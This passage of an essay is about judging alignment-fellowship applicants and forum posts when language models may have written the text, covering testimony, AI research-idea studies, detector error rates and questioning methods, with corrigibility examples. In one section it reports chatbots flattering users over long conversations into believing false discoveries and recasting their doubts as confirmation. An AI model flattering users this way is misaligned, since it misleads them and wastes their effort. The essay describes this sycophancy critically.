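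These applicants were all on the empirical track, and the test was optional for each stream. Judging a research direction in prose is fairly close to what conceptual researchers do, so a model might do equally well on a similar test for Theory applicants. However, MATS has no result showing this.

### Who can answer for the claims

The flagged answers would have been good if the applicants had thought of them. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT (2025), is about why it should matter who thought of them. Testimony here means text taken as a report of what its author believes and can defend.

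TsviBT argues that readers care mainly about the thinking that produced a text, and so should react differently to identical texts with different origins. Someone who asserts a claim implies that they believe it for good reasons and will explain it if asked. They also stake some reputation on it, and over time other people learn which subjects they are reliable about. Readers can ask the author for an example, or ask which alternatives they rejected, and watch the author's view change. A sentence pasted from a model is, in TsviBT's phrase, "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", so nobody vouches for it or can answer readers' questions about it.

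The essay also describes a dilemma for people who post AI text. If the text contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they don't know enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. TsviBT would rather read a clumsy or even literally incorrect attempt by someone struggling to express an idea, because a reader may still work out what the person meant. The passage about the off switch is a good example of such an attempt.

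Some commenters objected that language models do investigate and correct themselves, at least within a task. The case against presenting their text as one's own doesn't really depend on this, because, as LessWrong points out in its announcement, it is enough that somebody or something else produced the words. TsviBT concedes that this case weakens as the author changes more of the text.

Neel Nanda, who runs a research team at Google DeepMind and has mentored many MATS fellows, addressed this last point in the comments on the announcement. He said that he dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He produced several of his popular posts with substantial AI help. He proposed that authors should be able to declare that they stand behind a text as fully as if they had written it, and said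 that he cuts anything from the model that would be false testimony. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard, but had been surprised by how badly people judge whether they meet it. The moderators had no complaint about Nanda's posts.

A third view is that the origin of an idea doesn't matter. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025) warns at length about false discoveries but adds that an idea's validity depends on its content and how that fits the world, however people arrived at it.

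Readers don't need to know who wrote a text to judge an idea in it if they can check the content themselves. A commenter on TsviBT's essay compares two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model wrote both, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless.

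A conceptual argument is somewhere in between. Its steps are on the page, so a competent reader can check them in an afternoon without trusting anyone. Most readers have only a few minutes, and use what they know about the author to decide whether the argument is worth checking. An author who understands the argument can also repair it. If somebody objects that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the problem with the machines, whoever wrote the clumsy passage can look at that version and narrow the claim, while someone who pasted in the tidy sentence may have to go back to the model.

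The view that only content matters gives the wrong answer when a mentor is judging a person, because the mentor is choosing someone for work they haven't done yet. The tidy sentence is equally true whoever found the flaw, but it gives the mentor little reason to expect the applicant to find another unless the applicant found this one. TsviBT's argument is therefore strongest in selection. It doesn't depend on the claim that models lack minds, since a brilliant paragraph by another human would be just as misleading.

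Nanda's standard works well for Nanda, because readers know his earlier work and would remember if he couldn't defend a post. A newcomer who makes the same declaration has little reputation to lose, so it becomes informative only when somebody asks them about the text. Even then, a good defence shows that the newcomer understands the argument, which is valuable, but not that they thought of it.

Earlier drafts can sometimes show who thought of an idea in an AI-assisted text. LessWrong featured a post that the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris produced with Claude and then edited heavily. One commenter worried about its first-person lines, including one about Shlegeris's unsupervised time online as a teenager. Shlegeris published the draft he had written before involving the AI, and it contained those lines word for word.

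### Whether AI ideas that read well are good

A mentor might not care much whether an idea came from an AI if AI ideas were reliably good. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the best test of whether they are. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Another 58 experts then scored the papers out of 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

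| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also slightly lower, but with 19 human and 24 AI projects, that difference could be chance. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once there were results, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high costs. In six AI projects, the researchers had used an automatic evaluation instead of an expensive study with human raters, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusions.

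The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the size of the drop may no longer apply. Reviewers' scores for a proposal were mostly only weakly correlated with the scores for the finished project, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was negative. This finding is likely to hold for longer. Conceptual proposals usually aren't tested a second time in this way, so readers may never find out that they overrated one.

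AI graders may be worse at this. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had a Llama model generate 200 ideas from research available in June 2023, half of them using a system that first searched the literature. It then scored the ideas by whether they resembled papers published in the next 30 months, with more credit for papers that had many citations or appeared at a leading conference. The ideas based on the literature matched a later paper 81 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the rest, but another language model gave the two sets almost the same overall mark (7.44 and 7.40). Among the ideas based on the literature, those that the grader considered more novel tended to score lower against later papers (a correlation of −0.29).

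Jiang describes the overrated ideas as "grand but vague". One proposed a game-theoretic framework for alignment among several AI systems. The grader gave it 8 out of 10, but it matched no later paper. That doesn't prove the idea was bad, since this method penalises anything other researchers didn't pursue. The Llama model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Still, the polished paragraph on corrigibility is grand and vague in the same way.

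*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a similar way. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models, which could search the literature up to the end of 2025, with papers published in 2026 in four areas of AI. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. They often shared a paper's problem or motivation, but much less often its concrete approach or research plan.

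Experts also compared AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals scored below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which is evidence that they weren't good directions everyone else had overlooked. Several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best current models may well do better.

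Stronger systems with more resources have also had trouble with open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two trials in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the question, and that paper's authors rejected both results. This evidence is limited because there were only two trials and the graders had already settled on their own answers.

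Some evidence is more favourable. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated plans that AI produced in several steps. Their novelty scores averaged 4 out of 5 in AI and in climate research and 3.2 in chemistry and biotechnology, and they found that novel plans were no less feasible. But these are ratings of proposals, and ratings of that kind fell sharply in the study by Si and colleagues.

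An idea may also seem new only because the reader hasn't seen the original. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased existing work, matching its method step by step, or borrowed from it significantly. None of the sources got credit, and plagiarism software missed the copying. A mentor with only a few minutes is unlikely to catch it either. In conceptual work, the source could easily be an old forum post that uses different terms.

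None of these studies tested conceptual alignment proposals, but together they give a mentor good reason to check the concrete steps of a well-presented AI-generated idea before treating it as promising.

### Proofs that a computer can check

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the author or go by the quality of the prose to decide whether the theorem is true.

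Computers can verify only the mathematical parts of conceptual research. They could check the theorems in *Corrigibility*, but not whether its five conditions are the right ones or whether a real AI system would resemble the agent in the theorems. A model could therefore produce a valid proof about a badly chosen definition, and readers who see the proof called "verified" might become more confident in the definition too.

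Even in mathematics, checking a proof only tests the result. A newcomer who submits a correct proof found by a model contributes a theorem to the field but gives a mentor little evidence of their own mathematical ability.

### Newcomers misled by a chatbot's praise

The applicants discussed so far knew better than the reader where their ideas came from and how good they were. Other newcomers sincerely believe they have made a discovery because a chatbot's replies convinced them. Eggsyntax wrote in September 2025 that a growing number of people believed this, most often in subjects such as physics, mathematics, AI and consciousness. Typically they had published no peer-reviewed work in the area. They had used the model for help with the thinking and perhaps the mathematics, and its replies over a long conversation had affirmed that the result was important. The replies may even have described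 their doubts as a sign that the idea was right.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right, so a conversation can gradually go wrong. Suppose a newcomer says that corrigibility might follow from an AI system's understanding of its own fallibility. The chatbot calls this a deep insight and offers a more technical version. When the newcomer asks whether anyone has published the idea, the chatbot suggests a name for the framework. After twenty exchanges, the newcomer has a ten-page document with definitions and a confident conclusion, but nobody has tried to find a case where the idea fails.

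Eggsyntax recommends giving the document to a different model with no memory of the user, without revealing who wrote it, and deciding beforehand how much weight to put on the answer. Eggsyntax also advises against taking the criticism back to the original chatbot, which may talk the user out of it. The next step is to state a specific hypothesis, predict the result of an experiment that could refute it, and run the experiment.

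That step matters more, but it is impossible for many conceptual ideas. A commenter on the post objected that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment, and suggested asking whether people know the state of the art and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other researchers. Those questions suit conceptual research better. For example, a newcomer with a theory of corrigibility should be able to say what it implies about indifference and which of the five conditions it meets.

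The advice dates from 2025, and newer models may flatter less or criticise better. It can also discourage people whose ideas are sensible. One reader later said they recognised their own project in the list of warning signs and felt humiliated. The reader wrote to experts, never got a reply, and so decided to write something up for peer review, where experts would have to evaluate it in good faith.

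A reader who relies on testimony will find these newcomers hard to judge. They believe every claim, put their names to it and will answer questions for hours. Their confident tone is sincere, but it is almost no evidence of whether the idea is good, because the tone came from the chatbot.

### The person alone or the person with AI

A program that selects newcomers must decide whether to assess the applicant alone or the applicant working with a model. MATS has chosen the applicant alone, and for winter 2027 it bans AI writing in applications except where a test or form allows it. Nanda chose differently when recruiting for his own MATS stream in 2025. He had applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem and strongly encouraged them to use language models for both the code and the write-up, because he wanted to see how well they would do research with the tools they would actually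 have. He still rejected write-ups that read like careless AI output.

There is a good case for testing applicants to conceptual research without AI at some point. Fellows will get arguments from models every day, usually with no experiment or proof checker to catch the bad ones. An applicant who can find the flaw in indifference unaided is more likely to notice when a model misses one. But a ban on AI in take-home work also rewards people who break it without being caught, as the scores of the 24 flagged applicants suggest.

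Allowing AI removes that unfairness and makes the task more like the job. It also helps people such as the economist who has a good idea but none of the field's vocabulary. However, it is hard to find a task on which the applicant still makes a difference. A program can check a task by having a current model do it alone. If the model scores 64, as the best MATS applicants did on the taste test, a 64 from an applicant shows little more than access to the model.

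## Forum rules, program rules and AI-text detectors

A program that bans AI writing needs a way to find out who broke the ban. LessWrong has had a similar problem with posts since at least 2025, and its moderators have argued about it in public. Its rules have changed quickly, as have those of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Both sites now rely on detectors, software that estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it.

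### LessWrong's two policies

In March 2025 LessWrong published *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which let people write with AI if they added significant value to the model's text, vouched for all of it, left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoided the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. Moderators see only the finished post, so they had no obvious way to check how long someone had spent on it.

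LessWrong's moderators could check the style condition, and it came to dominate. A year later, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they wrote that it had amounted to a ban on AI text, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

The ban disadvantaged people who express themselves badly. Under the 2025 policy, one user explained that they needed Claude to turn their thoughts into normal speech, and pointed to two of their comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the one written alone had 1. The comments may also have differed in content, so this is only an anecdote, but the user's worry is understandable.

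Since March 2026, authors have had to put AI output in a marked block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light editing doesn't count. One moderator put the boundary somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, and now does so for established users too. The moderators said they would lower the threshold.

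The rules are stricter for new users. The moderators warned that a newcomer's post made up largely of AI blocks was unlikely to be approved, and a note now attached to the 2025 policy bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

The moderators' main reason was that readers take a post as testimony from its author. One moderator instead emphasized that posting a statement implies it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, whether or not it is the poster's own opinion, and that AI text weakens that assurance. This moderator worried more than the others about the site's culture and would have made the AI blocks look like quotations.

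Nanda objected that readers would take a block as a sign to ignore the text, and that the same rule applied to texts with very different amounts of human work. He suggested a scale instead. A moderator replied that a label such as "50% AI written" wouldn't help, because readers still couldn't tell whether the author had really been surprised by something or the model had made that up. Other users said that people who write closely with a model can't divide the result into human and AI blocks. One mainly wanted to know which facts and arguments came from a model, but the rule doesn't require anyone to disclose this.

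### The EA Forum's switch to automatic labels

The EA Forum first required authors, from 7 May 2026, to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, chose this rule because Tremlett had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth, and these wasted a lot of readers' time. They rejected a ban because some writers find language models very helpful and some readers don't mind. They also rejected leaving the matter to votes.

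The disclosure requirement lasted eight weeks. Some people added disclosures even when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially and endorsed it. On 3 July the forum dropped the requirement and began scanning every post with Pangram, a commercial detector. A post now gets either no label or one of "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and they expect some posts with a little AI writing to go unlabelled. Authors can dispute the labels on their posts. Comments don't get labels.

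Most of the objections date from the disclosure period but apply to labels too. Cotton-Barratt thought that a notice at the top implied something was wrong with the post, and that authors trying to avoid it might write worse posts. Tremlett answered that making AI drafting slightly less convenient was part of the aim, and he expected such cases to be rare. Another user, West, pointed out that one person can follow a model's faulty reasoning and write it up in their own words, while another uses a model to express ideas they have checked carefully. The rule applies only to the second person.

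Laing, who wanted stricter rules, replied that votes can sort good arguments from bad ones but can't show whether he is talking to a person, which he cares about for its own sake. That is a good reason for labels on a forum. It matters much less to a mentor, who mainly needs to know how well the applicant thinks, and for that purpose West's objection is more serious.

### Rules for applicants

MATS monitors applications for AI use and may disqualify applicants who break its ban. Funders of academic research have been more permissive. IASH, the University of Edinburgh's institute for advanced studies in the humanities, doesn't reject fellowship applications for disclosed AI use, but it may reject them at any stage for inappropriate use that the applicant concealed. It rejected several recent applications outright after finding large numbers of invented citations in them.

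UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* sets out the policy of Britain's main public research funder. UKRI expects applicants to be open about their use of AI and promises that this won't affect the assessment. Its examples of uses to declare include help with generating ideas and hypotheses.

Neither is an alignment program, but both fund research in the humanities, where a proposal is also mostly an argument in prose. UKRI's question is closer than MATS's ban to what a mentor wants to know, because it covers the ideas as well as the wording. It relies on honest answers, which the EA Forum had trouble getting, but UKRI's applicants have less reason to hide anything because they aren't penalized for disclosing AI use. Under a ban, applicants who used AI have a strong reason to hide it, so the program depends much more on its detector.

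### What a detector measures

A detector reads a text and gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like a model's. Whoever uses the detector picks a threshold and treats everything at or above it as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two possible errors as follows, where s is the score and τ the threshold:

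- false positive rate = probability that s ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text;
- false negative rate = probability that s < τ, given that a model wrote it.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false accusations but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, say 0.5 per cent, and then set the threshold to match. A fellowship that disqualifies people should presumably tolerate a lower rate than a forum that adds a label.

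AI-text detectors use different methods. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies through the text. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on examples to tell human from AI writing. All of them analyze only the text, without any information about how long the author spent on it, what notes they had or who thought of the argument.

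### Error rates by kind of text

Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI passages matched to them in length and content. On résumés, the three commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most 0.1 per cent of human texts and missed no AI texts. On blogs, they wrongly flagged at most 0.5 per cent of human texts and missed at most 4.5 per cent of AI texts. Restaurant reviews, which are short, were harder. The detectors wrongly flagged 0.8 to 2.2 per cent of the human reviews and missed up to 7 per cent of the AI ones. Pangram did best overall. A free detector built on older technology did far worse, wrongly flagging 31 to 78 per cent of human texts depending on the genre.

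These are best-case rates, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that worked best on the same texts they were testing. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a program that applies one threshold to every answer can't use the best one for each genre. Jabarian and Imas also tested other thresholds, and Pangram still performed well.

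Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict, which is closer to how a forum or fellowship would use a detector. It tested the June 2026 versions on 495 human passages by 99 established authors, all written before ChatGPT, and on passages by three newer models. The passages were about 500 words, similar to a long answer in a MATS application. The table gives the range across Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai.

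| Kind of text | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed, easiest condition | AI text missed, hardest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 0–1% | 0% | 4–19% |
| Fiction | 0–10% | 0–1% | 1–5% |
| Scientific writing | 0–1% | 0–1% | 24–29% |
| All | 0–4% | 0–1% | 10–18% |

All the false positives came from Originality.ai. Pangram and GPTZero had none, though with 495 passages their true false-positive rate could be about half a per cent or slightly more. Conceptual alignment research probably falls between the blogs and the scientific writing. In the hardest condition, all three detectors missed about a quarter of the AI-written science.

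Every passage in both tests came entirely from a person or entirely from a model. Many applicants do something in between, such as writing a draft and having a model improve the English, and these error rates don't apply to them. It isn't clear what the right verdict on their writing would be, since some programs would want to know about that kind of help and others wouldn't care.

Neither set of rates has a separate figure for people who write in a second language, who may be the applicants with the most to fear from a false positive. A detector that looks for predictable words could plausibly flag people with a small English vocabulary more often, and such people also have more reason to ask a model for corrections. A low average error rate doesn't show how often a detector is wrong about this group. A program could measure that by running its detector on essays that second-language applicants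 wrote under supervision.

Detectors may also mistake some native speakers' style for AI writing. In *A letter to the Editor* (2026), a new LessWrong member who signs as Richard reported that two detectors, one of them GPTZero, had rated three of his papers 55, 60 and 70 per cent likely to be AI-written. He said he had used no AI, and blamed the ratings on his formal, carefully structured prose and frequent dashes. He pointed out that LessWrong wants this kind of writing. Nobody can verify his account, and Epoch AI found no such errors by GPTZero, but its sample was 99 established authors rather than newcomers.

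If Richard is right about himself, he would face the same problem in several places, because MATS and the EA Forum both use Pangram, and comments on the new policy suggest that LessWrong does too. A newcomer whose natural style triggered Pangram could have one post rejected, another labelled and a fellowship application marked down, and three readers would each think they had independent evidence when they had all relied on the same detector.

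### Flagged answers in MATS applications

MATS ran Pangram on the written answers of its summer 2026 applicants. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37 per cent, had at least one answer that scored 0.9 or more. The share differed a lot between questions. Where applicants had a choice of two questions, the table gives both.

| Text | Number analysed | Flagged |
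|---|---|---|
| Common question on AI risks | 1,977 | 22% |
| Empirical track | 516 and 1,072 | 38% and 33% |
| Policy and strategy track | 116 and 291 | 42% and 44% |
| Technical governance track | 111 and 236 | 51% and 51% |
| Writing samples | 378 and 307 | 7% and 12% |

The writing samples probably have the lowest rates because people could submit something they had written earlier for another purpose. The governance and policy answers have the highest rates, and those tracks are closer to conceptual research than the empirical track is. The analysis has no figures for Theory applicants. Their rate may also have been high, though people who want to do theory may enjoy writing their own arguments more than most.

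Streams ranked 5.1 per cent of the 430 applicants whose answers to the common question were flagged, and 9.7 per cent of the 1,546 whose answers scored zero. Only one person scored anything in between. At the higher rate, streams would have ranked about 42 of the flagged applicants instead of 22. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An applicant's highest score on any answer only weakly predicted who was ranked, with an AUC of 0.574. The relationship was weaker still among the empirical applicants who reached the streams, with an AUC of 0.552.

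There are at least two explanations. Graders or mentors may have recognised AI writing and marked it down. Or the flagged answers may have been worse, perhaps because people who leave the writing to a model are on average less interested in the fellowship or have less to say. Flagged applicants also had slightly lower composite scores (1.47 against 1.69), which fits both explanations.

MATS acknowledges that it can't distinguish them, but still writes that the "current implicit penalty seems to work". Its summary of all its analyses recommends a more explicit policy, partly on the grounds that streams were already penalising AI text. The data don't establish that there was a penalty. To test for one, MATS could have a person rewrite some flagged answers in plain English without changing the content, and see whether graders who don't know about the rewriting give them higher marks. A clear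 rule is a good idea in any case, because applicants would then know what the program allows.

### A worked case with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 370 of them have a model write their answers. The detector has a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent, both chosen for illustration. It wrongly flags about 6 of the 630 people who wrote their own answers. It misses 74 of the 370 who used a model and flags the other 296. In total it flags about 302 applicants, about 2 per cent of them wrongly.

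| AI users | False positive rate | False negative rate | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 1% | 20% | 6 | 74 | 2% |
| 370 | 1% | 1% | 6 | 4 | 2% |
| 370 | 1% | 50% | 6 | 185 | 3% |
| 370 | 4% | 20% | 25 | 74 | 8% |
| 370 | 10% | 20% | 63 | 74 | 18% |
| 50 | 1% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 4% | 20% | 38 | 10 | 49% |

If 370 applicants use AI, nearly every flag from a good detector is correct. The bigger problem is the 74 AI users it misses, who compete with honest applicants and may have better-looking answers. If MATS's ban works and only 50 applicants use AI, the same detector correctly flags 40 of them but also flags about 10 honest applicants. A flag is then much weaker evidence against any one person, so a program should be more careful about disqualifying people once its ban has started to work.

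Analysing several answers per applicant also raises the number of false flags. MATS counted an applicant if any of their answers scored high, and the average applicant had about 2.4 answers analysed. If each honest answer carried an independent 1 per cent risk, about 15 honest applicants would be flagged instead of 6. The errors probably aren't independent, since a style that triggers the detector once may well trigger it again, so the real number would be between 6 and 15.

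A low average false positive rate can also hide a high rate for some people. Suppose 200 of the 630 honest applicants write in a second language and have a false positive rate of 5 per cent, while the rest have a rate of 1 per cent. The detector then wrongly flags 10 of the 200 and about 4 of the other 430. The overall rate is only 2.3 per cent, but second-language writers make up about 70 per cent of those wrongly flagged and only about a third of the honest applicants.

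The share of applicants flagged can also differ from the share who used AI. If 37 per cent are flagged and the detector has the error rates in the first row, the share who used AI is (0.37 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 46 per cent. Nobody knows the detector's error rates for MATS's applicants, so the true share could be higher or lower than the reported 37 per cent.

Whether six wrong flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. An author on the EA Forum can dispute a label while the post stays up. On LessWrong, an author who stands behind all of a heavily AI-edited text can ask the moderators for permission to leave out the blocks. MATS does not mention an appeal in its published rule for applicants, and an applicant who is wrongly disqualified loses the chance of a summer's funded work.

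### Good and bad ideas behind the same score

Even a detector that made no errors would identify only whether a person or a model chose the words. If a model put the economist's letter into the field's vocabulary, the detector would flag it, though the idea is still the economist's. It should pass an applicant who got the point about the off switch from a model but explained it in their own English, and it should pass the polished paragraph on corrigibility if somebody wrote it unaided. In practice, a low score doesn't rule out substantial AI help, since LessWrong's detector scored four of Nanda's AI-assisted posts at zero.

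LessWrong has also had a problem with a post's content. Its moderators had selected a post about solar storms for special attention, and its author had used language models in the research. A user later reported that an expert had found the plasma physics in it mostly wrong. A moderator who had defended the selection tentatively conceded that the post contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought its central claim was fine and that complaints about the use of AI in the research missed the point. A rule about wording would not have caught the errors, because finding them required a reader who knew plasma physics.

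Detectors can still help with sorting. Tremlett and Francis say that posts written entirely by AI are overwhelmingly likely to be low in quality or off topic. If so, a moderator facing dozens of new posts can reasonably read the flagged ones last. The link between AI text and low quality looks much weaker at MATS, where streams ranked about 22 people whose answer on AI risks was flagged. Rejecting all 430 flagged applicants unread would have saved a lot of time, but the streams would have lost those 22.

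The link between AI wording and poor content will probably also weaken as models improve, even if the detectors stay accurate. The flagged applicants' high scores on MATS's research-taste test are an early sign of this. Tremlett himself suggests that readers may one day prefer a post that an AI has checked.

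## Ways to examine the thinking behind a text

A mentor who knows alignment can examine a conceptual proposal much as an expert examined the post about solar storms. Some checks take only a few minutes. Others involve questioning the author, which takes longer but shows whether they understand the argument they submitted.

### Checks on the page

The simplest check is to restate the main claim without its technical terms, as Yudkowsky recommended in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). In his example, two people disagree about whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they can't use the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other says that nobody hears anything, and they turn out to agree.

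Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the forbidden one. LessWrong's page on the technique, *Rationalist Taboo*, describes a similar procedure in philosophy called "unpacking", where a synonym doesn't count and the writer has to spell out the parts of the idea. If the polished passage used "deference" instead of "corrigibility", it would sound just as deep. When the idea is spelled out, the passage expresses a hope that nearly everyone in the field shares. The clumsy passage has hardly any technical terms, so it loses nothing when they are spelled out.

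A reader who knows the field may restate a better idea than the author had, so the restatement should use only what is on the page. Replacing a technical term with plain words can also lose content. "Corrigible" can stand for all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set, but "accepts correction" covers only some of them. Being unable to rephrase a word also doesn't prove that it is meaningless, since few people could explain "red".

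A reader can also ask what the claim rules out. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a list of norms for discussion, recommends pointing out ways to test an assertion whenever one notices them. In conceptual work, the test is often a design that must fail if the claim is true. The clumsy passage rules out equal scores as a complete solution to the shutdown problem. The polished passage criticises approaches that treat shutdown as an isolated behaviour without naming any.

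Text written largely by a language model may fail this check more often. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model however they liked. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took neither side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those without an opinion may have relied on it more. A neutral answer can also be right, and a good question can be valuable even if it doesn't yet rule anything out.

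A worked case is an example that the author follows through to a result. In the clumsy passage, making the other machine obey the button takes a bit more work, and this detail causes the failure. If it took no extra work, the AI would have no reason to prefer either machine. Readers can learn what an argument depends on by changing a detail like this. An example that only illustrates the topic, such as the remark that corrigibility matters for medical AI, has no such detail. But authors pick cases that suit them, and a language model will supply one on request, so a good case is stronger evidence for the argument than for the applicant's ability.

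The clumsy passage does worse when a reader compares it with the nearest existing idea, because it repeats a theorem from a 2015 paper. A forum looking for new ideas should give it little credit. A mentor might still be impressed, since someone who rediscovers a theorem unaided can probably find other results. The polished passage repeats a hope from the same paper, which takes much less ability to rediscover.

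*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compared points made by people and by language models in peer reviews. About 83 per cent of the models' points either applied to the whole field or were already explicit in the paper under review. People more often brought in outside knowledge (28 per cent of their points, against 3 per cent of the models') or a judgement of their own (29 per cent against 11 per cent). The models were not the strongest available, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, when the nearest idea is hard to find, a mentor can ask whether a paragraph could appear unchanged in somebody else's proposal.

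Finally, the reader should score the claims before scoring the writing, and quote the sentence that earns each mark. Rezaei and Lovorn's raters gave an essay without sources more than half the marks for citing them, which they could hardly have done if they'd had to quote a citation. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, had AI graders quote the transcript for every score in an oral exam. The course instructor had graded more generously than the stricter models, but accepted most of their lower scores after reading the quotations. This comparison was informal, and the instructor may have deferred to the models. The rule can't completely remove the effect of fluency, because a grader has to read the prose to find the claims.

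### Questions for the author

*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends oral exam questions that also suit conceptual research. The examiner asks what goes wrong if a condition is removed from a definition, asks for examples at the edge of where a theorem applies, and has the student find and repair the fault in a failed argument. A mentor could similarly remove the condition about successors from a definition of corrigibility and ask what goes wrong. A good answer is that the system could obey its shutdown button and still build a successor that doesn't.

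| Question | Good answer | Bad answer | How the question can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you give an example that isn't in your text? | A new case with the detail that makes the claim hold | The old case with new names | Some people need a day to think of one |
| What about this counterexample? | Narrows the claim, or shows why the case doesn't count | Repeats the claim, or gives in at once | The mentor may be wrong and the applicant too polite to argue |
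| What if this assumption were false? | Follows the change through to the conclusion | "It would be more complicated" | It also tests how much the applicant has read |
| Which part do you trust least? | A particular step, and what would settle it | "More research is needed" | Honest people lose marks if the mentor counts the doubt against them |
| How did you come to the idea? | A source, a dead end or an earlier version | A general interest in the topic | People forget, and can make up a good story |

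Applicants may concede an objection just to be polite. A mentor can check for this by sometimes raising a flawed objection and seeing whether the applicant defends the claim. In fairness, the mentor should tell applicants beforehand that this may happen. The question about where an idea came from should count least, because Zindulka and colleagues found that people often misremember which ideas came from a chatbot. But it invites applicants to mention AI help, and they will do so more often if the mentor never penalises them for it.

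### The two passages under questioning

Suppose Anna submitted the polished passage on corrigibility and Ben submitted the clumsy one. These are answers they might give.

| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A new example | "A medical AI that knew it could be wrong would welcome correction from doctors." | "It might let the battery in the off switch run down. Changing it takes time and it scores the same anyway." |
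| A counterexample | Asked about an AI that is sure it's right: "Deference would be part of how it sees itself, so it would still defer." | Told that Armstrong's version avoids the problem: "Then I'm only right about the version where the scores come out equal. What does his do instead?" |
| The least trusted part | "How to implement this at scale." | "Whether anyone would really build one with exactly equal scores." |
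| The origin of the idea | "I've always been interested in trust." | "I was trying to show that equal scores worked, and got stuck on the other machine." |

Anna's example restates the passage with doctors in it, and her reply to the counterexample assumes what she needs to show. Ben's battery example applies the same mechanism to a new case, and he narrows his claim exactly as far as the objection requires. These answers confirm what the checks of the written text suggested.

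Suppose instead that Anna answers the first question by saying that an AI which is unsure about its plan gains by letting people stop it, and gives numbers. A good plan is worth 10, a bad one -10, and doing nothing 0. The AI is 60 per cent sure its plan is good, and its overseers judge plans correctly 95 per cent of the time.

- If it acts without asking, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it lets the overseers decide, it expects 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5.

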